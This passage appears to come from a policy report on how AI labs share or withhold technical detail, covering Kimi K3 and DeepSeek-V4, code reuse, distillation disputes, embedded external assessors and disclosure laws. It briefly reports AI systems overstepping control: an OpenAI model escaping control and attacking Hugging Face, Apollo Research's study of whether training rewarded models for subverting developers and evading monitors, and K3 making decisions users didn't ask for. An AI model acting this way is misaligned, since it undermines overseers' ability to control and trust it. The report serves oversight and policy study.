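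Chinese labs use published American work too. K3's experts operate on a compressed version of each token, an idea that vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) credits to NVIDIA. DeepSeek cites OpenAI and an earlier academic paper for a small change to V4's attention that lets a layer attend to almost nothing.

### Western models and shared code

The clearest Western case is Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025. The researcher Sebastian Raschka found that its architecture was almost identical to DeepSeek-V3's, except that it had half as many experts, each twice the size. The American start-up Arcee used fine-grained experts and Muon in its Trinity Large model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose so little about architecture that outsiders can't tell whether their closed models use any of these techniques.

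Shared code suggests that borrowing is very common. In Hugging Face's transformers library, the code for each model contains three core blocks: attention, the feed-forward part, and the layer that combines them. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 architectures added to the library in 2025 take at least two of these blocks from another model.

| Year | Architectures added | Taking at least two core blocks from another model |
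|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2025 | 48 | 39 (81%) |
| 2026, to 13 November | 43 | 38 (88%) |

Meta's Llama is the most common source of borrowed blocks, with 80 in 47 architectures. DeepSeek-V3 is next with 13, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-MoE with 12 and Mistral with 10.

Part of the rise comes from a change around 2024, when the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of older ones, so new entries now reuse code by default. Türkoğlu can't separate this effect from real growth in borrowing, and he warns that the counts measure code reuse, not influence on design. Llama's blocks may be reused so often partly because its code was already in the library to copy. Llama itself largely combined parts that earlier papers had proposed, as Meta acknowledged.

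The amount of shared code is also a poor measure of how much a rival gained. In the library, the attention block of Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional feature that is off by default. Yet the finished models differ greatly in ability because the companies trained them on different data, for different lengths of time and with different methods. The 47 borrowers of Llama's code also vary in quality, which suggests that architecture is not what rivals mainly lack.

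### What Moonshot released with Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights and a 47-page report in July 2026. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* also lists six code repositories under the permissive MIT and Apache licences, which makes Kimi K3 a good case for studying what code adds to a report.

Moonshot's K3 report is detailed enough for others to rebuild the architecture. Tim Rots did so in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*. His version of the full design has 2.778 trillion parameters, compared with 2.78 trillion in the report, though he had to choose values for nine settings that the report's main table leaves out. He trained only a tiny version with 20 million parameters, and says he can't reproduce any of K3's test scores because Moonshot hasn't released its training data or in-house tests.

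A lab that knows the equations may still be unable to run them quickly. Most of K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the growing store of notes with a fixed-size table. For each token, the layer fades the old contents, erases whatever is stored under a similar key, and writes the new entry. A simple program can do this in three lines, but it needs a million sequential steps to read a million tokens and can't use the chip's fastest circuits. Moonshot's released code, FlashKDA, processes 16 tokens together, which cuts the sequence to 62,500 steps.

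FlashKDA works because Moonshot also changed the layer. The fast method divides by the fraction of the table that survives 16 rounds of fading. In an earlier model, this fraction could get so close to zero that the result was too large for the chip's 16-bit number format. In K3, every round keeps at least e⁻⁵ of the contents, or about 0.7%, so the result can't exceed e⁸⁰ ≈ 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is below the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An outsider could find the limit of −5 in the code, but would probably need the report to understand why Moonshot chose it.

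Moonshot also released MoonEP, a library for training with experts spread over many chips. The other chips must wait for the busiest one, so a single popular expert can slow them all down. According to the *MoonEP* documentation, the library temporarily copies popular experts to other chips so that every chip receives exactly the same number of tokens. A rival could have written something similar from the description in the report, but doing so would have required skilled engineers and time.

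Outsiders soon improved the code. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, adapted FlashKDA to more kinds of chip. Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, then made it faster on NVIDIA's H100. Within a day, the vLLM team tested his changes on newer chips and added them to its version. Anyone who runs K3 with vLLM benefits, including companies that compete with Moonshot for customers.

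Moonshot's report describes a draft model, a small network that guesses the next few tokens so that K3 can check them all in one pass, but Moonshot left it out of the release. Inferact, a company that works with the vLLM team, trained a replacement and published it on the day the weights came out. The replacement raised K3's output for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 NVIDIA chips. K3 produced about 4.7 tokens per check on code, where the next token is fairly predictable, and 2.6 on creative writing.

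The replacement uses a method called DSpark, which alphasignalai's *How DSpark Speeds Up LLM Inference by Deciding What Not to Verify* credits to DeepSeek and Peking University. DeepSeek's published research therefore made a rival's model three times faster. Inferact adapted its training recipe from DeepSeek's code and used only about 150,000 examples, according to its *Kimi-K3 DSpark*. Moonshot gained little by keeping its draft model to itself. However, the report alone would not have been enough. Inferact needed K3's weights because a draft model learns from the large model's internal calculations.

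Moonshot put stricter terms on the weights than on the code. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the K2 and K3 licences. For K2, a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the name "Kimi K2". For K3, companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

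The licence covers the weights, but anyone can use the ideas in the report. Moonshot seems to worry more about other companies selling K3 than about other labs learning from it. Few customers can run K3 themselves, since it needs eight chips even on the newest NVIDIA servers, so most will buy access from Moonshot or a cloud company. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* reports that Moonshot wants a share of what those companies earn. When K3's weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, and Willison found that most charged the same price as Moonshot.

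### Why labs publish

Labs usually give brief, public-spirited reasons for publishing. Moonshot AI says it released K3's weights to support research and speed up the adoption of advanced AI, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives much the same explanation for an earlier model. Company leaders have been more specific elsewhere. On a call with investors in February 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that outside developers improve Meta's open software, that open software often becomes the industry standard, and that openness helps Meta recruit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only temporary protection and that a company's lasting advantage is its team. He also said publishing earns respect and attracts talent.

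Publishing plausibly helps labs recruit, because researchers build their reputations on published work, but nobody has measured how many people join a lab for this reason. There is better evidence that it brings labs outside engineering help. Moonshot contributed code to vLLM that lets K3 reuse its earlier work on a repeated prompt, and the vLLM team extended this to every model with a similar mix of layers. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes how outside developers had software for running V4 and training it further ready on the day of release, some of it adapted from code written for Z.ai's GLM-5. Otherwise, DeepSeek would have had to do more of this work itself or leave its users to struggle.

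DeepSeek also uses its report to ask for better hardware. It calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing speed. Faster connections hardly help beyond that point, so DeepSeek advises chip designers to use the space for something else. It also asks for more electrical headroom and faster signalling between chips. DeepSeek says it hopes to help hardware companies design efficient products. If they follow its advice, their next chips will suit DeepSeek's models particularly well.

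Some companies benefit when models become cheap because they sell something else. Zuckerberg made this argument in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, writing that selling access to models isn't Meta's business. Giving Llama away therefore cost Meta little revenue but put pressure on companies that do sell access. NVIDIA probably has a similar interest, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips. This is an inference from NVIDIA's business, and the idea that Meta meant to hurt its rivals is also an inference. The argument fits Moonshot poorly because Moonshot sells access to Kimi, which may also be why it tightened its licence.

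Governments have their own reasons to encourage openness. The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 says that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards. China's State Council called for more support for open-source AI the following month. But neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot gives national strategy as a reason in the V4 report or the K3 launch post, and both companies were publishing before these plans appeared. Government policy therefore seems more likely to make openness easier for them than to explain their decisions. American companies also lobby for openness. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, says that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and IBM were among 25 companies that signed an open letter in July 2026 asking Congress not to restrict open models too early.

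### Signs of retreat

Several companies known for openness have become more careful. In July 2025, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta then launched its Muse models without downloadable weights and released an open version only later. The change fits the commercial explanation, because a company that wants to sell its best model has less reason to give it away. It also fits Zuckerberg's stated concern about safety.

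Alibaba is a weaker example. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba says rivals the best American models. Alibaba did not release the weights, but it hadn't released those of Qwen3-Max in 2025 either. It seems to have kept to its practice of publishing smaller models and selling the largest.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. Google has more reason than most to fear helping its rivals, because its researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. If components take over a year to reach a rival's main model, as MLA and Muon did, another six months would slow rivals noticeably but wouldn't stop them.

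Moonshot's stricter licence is another kind of retreat from openness, although the company published more code with K3 than many labs ever do. A lab can open some parts of its work while closing others, so describing the whole industry as moving in one direction is misleading.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates from the past year or so range from about three months to eight:

| Source | Open-weight models | Estimated gap to the best closed models |
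|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | About 3 months on average |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months in reasoning |
| CAISI, 2026 | V4-Pro | About 8 months overall |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months in hacking |

These figures don't form a trend, because the sources used different tests. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about the same model, and DeepSeek stood to benefit from the smaller number.

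K3 narrowed the gap on some measures. According to codepointer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 points on its Intelligence Index, placing it fourth of 580 models. Claude Fable 5 led with 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 58.9, while the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51.1. But in the British and American institutes' simulated network attack, K3 got a little over half as far as the best closed models. Moonshot AI admits a noticeable gap in how well K3 works for users, and warns that it sometimes makes decisions users didn't ask for. Both sides have since released stronger models, including Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so K3's position in July is only a rough guide to the gap now.

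### How much of the catching up comes from reports?

Reports clearly help open-weight labs keep up with each other. It is less clear whether they help those labs catch up with the closed leaders, because OpenAI and Anthropic can use anything that DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes while keeping their own best methods secret.

In a simple model with invented numbers, five open labs each discover one improvement a year that cuts the computing power they need by 10%, while a closed lab discovers two such improvements a year.

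| | Each open lab needs | The closed lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 90% | 81% |
| Open labs publish, all seven discoveries differ | 59% | 48% |
| Open labs publish, the closed lab's two are among their five | 59% | 59% |

In the second case everyone improves, but the closed lab's relative lead grows because it uses all seven discoveries and the open labs use only five. In the third case the lead disappears. So publication helps the open labs catch up if they rediscover what the leaders already know, but not if their discoveries are new to everyone.

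DeepSeek-R1 looks like rediscovery. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how the model was trained. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results, and other groups soon repeated it. OpenAI probably learned much less from the paper than those groups did. Muon may be closer to the second case, since it began in public and the closed labs could adopt it as easily as DeepSeek could.

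Labs can also reach the same result without reading each other's work. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained by a similar method, within days of R1, too soon to have learned from DeepSeek's paper. In 2026 both companies replaced the standard connection between layers, each in its own way. They may have influenced each other, but labs working on similar models with similar chips also run into the same problems. Knowing that something works can help too. Once OpenAI had shown o1, other labs knew reasoning was worth spending money on.

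Researchers who change companies take knowledge with them that no report contains. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, moved to ByteDance in 2025 to lead research in its AI division. A new employee can tell colleagues which experiments failed and which settings matter, and this may be worth more than a list of components. But companies rarely reveal what they learn from a new hire, so outsiders can't compare the effect of hiring someone with that of a published paper.

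American labs give another explanation, that Chinese companies copy their models through distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this, and repeated the charge in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

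DeepSeek had denied to *Nature*'s referees that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that reply doesn't address Anthropic's later charge. Lambert argued that the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek was too small to have mattered much, and noted that distillation is common throughout the industry. The dispute is mostly about permission, since Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, while DeepSeek's licence allows it.

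DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into much smaller models with only 800,000 examples. Anthropic attributes less than a fifth as many exchanges to DeepSeek, but more than four times as many to Moonshot. If Anthropic's count is right and most of the exchanges were usable, Moonshot could have collected enough to make a real difference to its models in the areas it chose. Anthropic identified the accounts itself and has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't check the logs.

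Even a lot of copying would leave much of K3 unexplained. Claude's outputs can teach a model to answer, plan or use tools, but they don't show how to train 896 experts without some going unused. Moonshot had to develop or borrow the engineering for that, and its report and code show that it did both. Copying also doesn't reduce the cost of pretraining K3, which has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.

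Moonshot says that K3's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, and credits the architecture, the data and the training recipe together. That gain reflects ideas from DeepSeek and NVIDIA, Moonshot's own inventions, and perhaps things that new employees already knew. Ablations could separate the effects of the published components if Moonshot ran them at a large enough scale and released the results. Finding out how much K3 learned from Claude would require searching the training data, which Moonshot has kept private.

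## What are the reasons for withholding detail, and can private access replace publication?

Labs have good reasons to withhold some material, such as collections of hazardous text and, at least for a while, new methods that would help rivals. They have much weaker reasons to withhold safety methods and most test results. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let selected outsiders examine some of what they don't publish. This private access is a useful addition to publication because the assessors can investigate questions that few published reports would answer. It is a poor replacement for publication because other researchers can't repeat the assessors' work.

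### Competition and copyright

OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size and training method in 2023. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons, saying that some information could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive.

Competition gives labs a sound business reason to withhold a new method that rivals can't work out from the weights. A lab may run many failed experiments to find one improvement, and a rival that reads about the result can skip most of them. Withholding may also serve the public, because labs might do less research if they couldn't profit from it. But the argument weakens as a method ages and its inventor moves on to something better, as DeepSeek did with its MLA attention design. A lab that published after a year or two would probably keep most of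 the benefit, so competition justifies delay better than it justifies permanent secrecy.

Copyright gives labs a reason to say little about their data. Meta's paper on the first Llama listed among its sources Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 without naming its data sources. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but the legal risk of disclosure was clear. A judge ruled for Meta in 2025, largely because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

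Legal risk explains well why labs keep their training data secret, but it doesn't justify the secrecy, since authors can't enforce their rights if they don't know that a lab used their work. Labs have a better case for withholding a text when they are allowed to train on it but not redistribute it, as with part of NVIDIA's Nemotron data, though they could still name the source.

### Misuse

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They warned researchers against assuming that the answer from computer security also applies to AI. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the software's maker can fix it, sometimes within days, but there is no similar fix for people's tendency to believe a convincing fake recording. In their framework, the balance depends on whether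 attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find and spread a remedy.

The answers to these questions differ across parts of the training record. DeepSeek's remedy for loss spikes is useful only to someone with enough chips to train a very large model, and a criminal who wants such a model can download V4-Pro. The biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their training text would help attackers more than defenders. Most defenders need only a description of the filter, so the researchers were right to publish their method and withhold the documents.

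In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They say an assessment should also consider existing defences and how easily society could adapt. They found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

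The same test works for a report as for the release of weights. If a lab has already released the weights, the report adds risk only if it helps an attacker do something that the weights alone don't allow. Most accounts of architecture and pretraining add very little. Misuse is therefore a weak reason for an open-weight lab to publish a thin report. It is a stronger reason to withhold a recipe for removing a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did after its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

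### Racing between labs

A lab may also fear that its publications will speed up the whole field. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argued that the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, but that openness about science and source code could tighten competition around the time labs build very advanced AI. In an invented example, a lab is nine months ahead and wants to spend six months on safety work before its next step. If publication cuts its lead to four months, it can finish the work only by letting a rival overtake it.

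The safety argument for secrecy depends on which lab is ahead and what it does with its lead. If it uses the lead to launch products sooner, its secrecy doesn't make anyone safer. And if the leading lab is careless, openness may help more careful labs catch up.

Withholding research ideas may also achieve little, because many other teams could afford to find such ideas themselves. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers how governments could enforce an international halt to superintelligence development, and includes review of papers before publication among 28 possible measures. Scher argues that a halt would have to restrict research as well as chips, and cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations, for around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At the chip speed implied by DeepSeek's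 figures for V3, that many operations would take about 840 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,700 at $2 an hour.

However, Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that large tests are expensive. Rivals may therefore most want to learn from a report whether a method works at scale. Moonshot's paper on the Muon optimiser provided this kind of evidence for an idea that was already public.

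Outsiders usually can't tell whether a lab withholds detail because it fears a race or because it wants to win one, since either motive would lead it to withhold the same information. Both motives are plausible for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the pace of development, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation it expected to exceed $2 trillion.

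### Which details carry which risks

Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices. He considered openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in both the short and the long run, and was less sure about openness on capabilities. The same approach suggests different treatment for the main kinds of detail in a technical report:

| Kind of detail | Main risk of publishing | What outsiders gain | Reasonable treatment |
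|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency methods | Rivals catch up or the race speeds up | Cheaper models, and a chance to test the claims | Publish, perhaps after a delay |
| Hazardous data | Attackers save time and money | Little that a good description wouldn't give them | Withhold the data and describe the filter |
| Safety methods | Attackers look for gaps | Other labs can adopt and improve the methods | Publish, except for details that help people evade them |
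| Test results | Rivals learn what is possible | Warning of dangerous abilities, and a basis for retesting | Publish scores and settings, but keep some questions private |

Publishing test results carries some risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams in a simple mathematical model of an AI race took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. But governments can't prepare for a dangerous ability they don't know about, and rivals usually learn what a model can do anyway once it is on sale.

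Some facts, such as the amount of reinforcement learning behind GPT-5.4 Thinking, would be useful to both rivals and safety reviewers. A lab that relies on publication must tell both groups or neither, whereas private access would let it tell only the reviewers.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

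Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and aren't chosen by the bank, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

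METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Under the terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic may redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

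### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that examines model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the calculations inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes common rules for these pilot assessments, including periods in which assessors may have to delay publication.

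| Assessor | What it may examine | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI's common rules |
| Transluce | A handful of models, their full reasoning, selected alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
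| Goodfire | Calculations inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research has some of the most relevant access for questions about the training record. A team of six will spend four months on questions such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI will give the team records of interventions in training, which outsiders lack when they try to judge whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted.

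Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions essential to the agreement.

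Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI keeps much of the control. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. The full findings, including those on unreleased models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so readers of the public version will learn nothing specific about these models, which Transluce could examine only from inside the company.

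OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but concluded that they fell short of this pledge, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may improve safety, but it shouldn't count as independent review as much as the other three's work does.

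### What private access adds

Inside access can reveal problems that neither a technical report nor the final weights would show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before release, and the danger may depend on whether its monitors cover all that use. Apollo's example is an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model that had escaped control. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

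METR has also used private access to challenge a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI speeding up AI research, and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR said Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

A second case came in August, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.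 In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but it left out that Anthropic considered a speed-up of more than two plausible, which was the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

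### Can anyone repeat the assessors' work?

METR's largest assessment of Anthropic relied on private evidence that readers cannot examine. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying internal data on models, training compute and staffing, reading staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

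METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Other researchers would need the underlying data to argue about which analysis is best, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the narrow categories it announced in October.

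METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still can't check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report because it could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A rival might well learn something from the full report, which is a reason not to publish it but a weaker reason to stop a few legislators or a second team of experts from reading it in confidence.

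Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that researchers can't develop reliable standards for measuring risk while they depend on judgements they can't inspect. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants have agreed on rules for what the accounts should contain. No such rules exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies report tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests.

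Private review seems to work better for simple facts than for the hardest questions, such as how to measure acceleration or interpret a model's hidden reasoning. An assessor with the reward code and the logs can report whether a grader saw the model's reasoning, and readers have to trust only that the assessor looked carefully and saw the right files. For a disputed estimate, they also have to trust a long series of choices about method.

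A lab can sometimes publish evidence about the pace of progress without publishing the methods behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well successive base models predicted a fixed collection of its own code, while revealing very little about how it trained the models. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anyone can redo the calculation from the published record.

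Assessors could make more of their work repeatable, even under the present terms, by publishing the code for their tests and running the same tests on open-weight models, where others can check the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) similarly cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

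### What the law makes public

Companies can change voluntary arrangements whenever they like. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the second *International AI Safety Report*, most risk management in the industry is voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. These laws make developers publish some information and send much of the rest only to regulators:

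| Law | What the developer must publish | What goes to regulators or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | A summary of training content | Technical documentation for regulators on request, and a shorter version for companies that build on the model |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same summary | Also safety tests, and reports of serious incidents |
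| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

The technical documentation the EU requires from AI developers covers much of what outsiders want from a technical report, including the architecture, the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the training compute and the energy used. But developers give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only on request, and those authorities must protect trade secrets. A regulator could use it to check a developer's claims, but researchers who wanted to repeat the training would not have access to it.

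The public summary of training content is more useful to copyright holders than to engineers. In the Commission's template, model providers name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most text. They give only a broad range for the amount of text, and the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion, and V4-Pro, with 33 trillion. That range is too broad for anyone to estimate the training compute from it.

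Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation, or the version for other companies, if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. They still have to publish the summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. The licence also has to be open, and under the Commission's guidelines, requiring separate commercial agreements can disqualify it. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't.

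California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. For each new frontier model, these large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish the model's size, training data or training methods. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires a general description of training datasets.

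The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Compulsory audits would fix one weakness of the present pilots, which is that a company can end them. But the public won't see the evidence unless the auditors can publish it.

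### DeepSeek-V4's model card

DeepSeek's documents for V4 show how a card can meet many of a regulator's headings and still be of little use to a researcher. Besides its long technical report, DeepSeek (2026) published an eight-page model card with much less detail:

| | Technical report | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Equations, layer and expert counts | One paragraph and parameter counts |
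| Amount of training text | 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro | Not given |
| Account of the data | Broad subjects and some filtering | Public and licensed data, in general terms |
| Training settings and failures | Learning rates, batch sizes, loss spikes | Only the name of the optimiser |
| Test scores | Many | None |

The card has no safety results or figures for training compute or energy, but it does give a few facts about where the data came from. DeepSeek says it licenses some datasets from other companies, and that a small portion of the question-and-answer examples used in later training may draw on what users typed. These facts matter to publishers and users, though an engineer would learn almost nothing from them.

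The layout of DeepSeek's card closely follows the Model Documentation Form in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though the card doesn't mention the EU. The first four headings (general information, model properties, distribution and licences, and use) are practically the same, as are many of the entries beneath them. The card lists "N/A" under model dependencies, which on the EU form means that the model isn't a modified version of an earlier one. Islam and Zaman could no longer find this kind of information about ancestry for V4-Flash.

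The card leaves out the form's sections on the training process, computing resources and energy. Those entries are mostly for regulators, so DeepSeek could follow the part meant for business customers without publishing them. The form has no section for safety test results. The card therefore looks like an adapted version of the form's customer part, though it describes the data more vaguely than the form asks. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek has given regulators anything more.

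### V4-Pro and the EU's compute threshold

Under the AI Act, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives an estimate for V4-Pro:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Both the card and the technical report give 49 billion active parameters, but only the report gives the number of training tokens, 33 trillion, which outsiders can't check. The estimate from these figures is 97% of the threshold. Because both figures are rounded, the estimate could be between about 9.5 and 9.9 × 10²⁴, still just below the threshold.

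However, the estimate covers only pretraining, while the law counts all the computing that a developer uses to improve a model before release. The Act's preamble mentions fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The rule of thumb also leaves out the computing needed to compare tokens with each other in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text.

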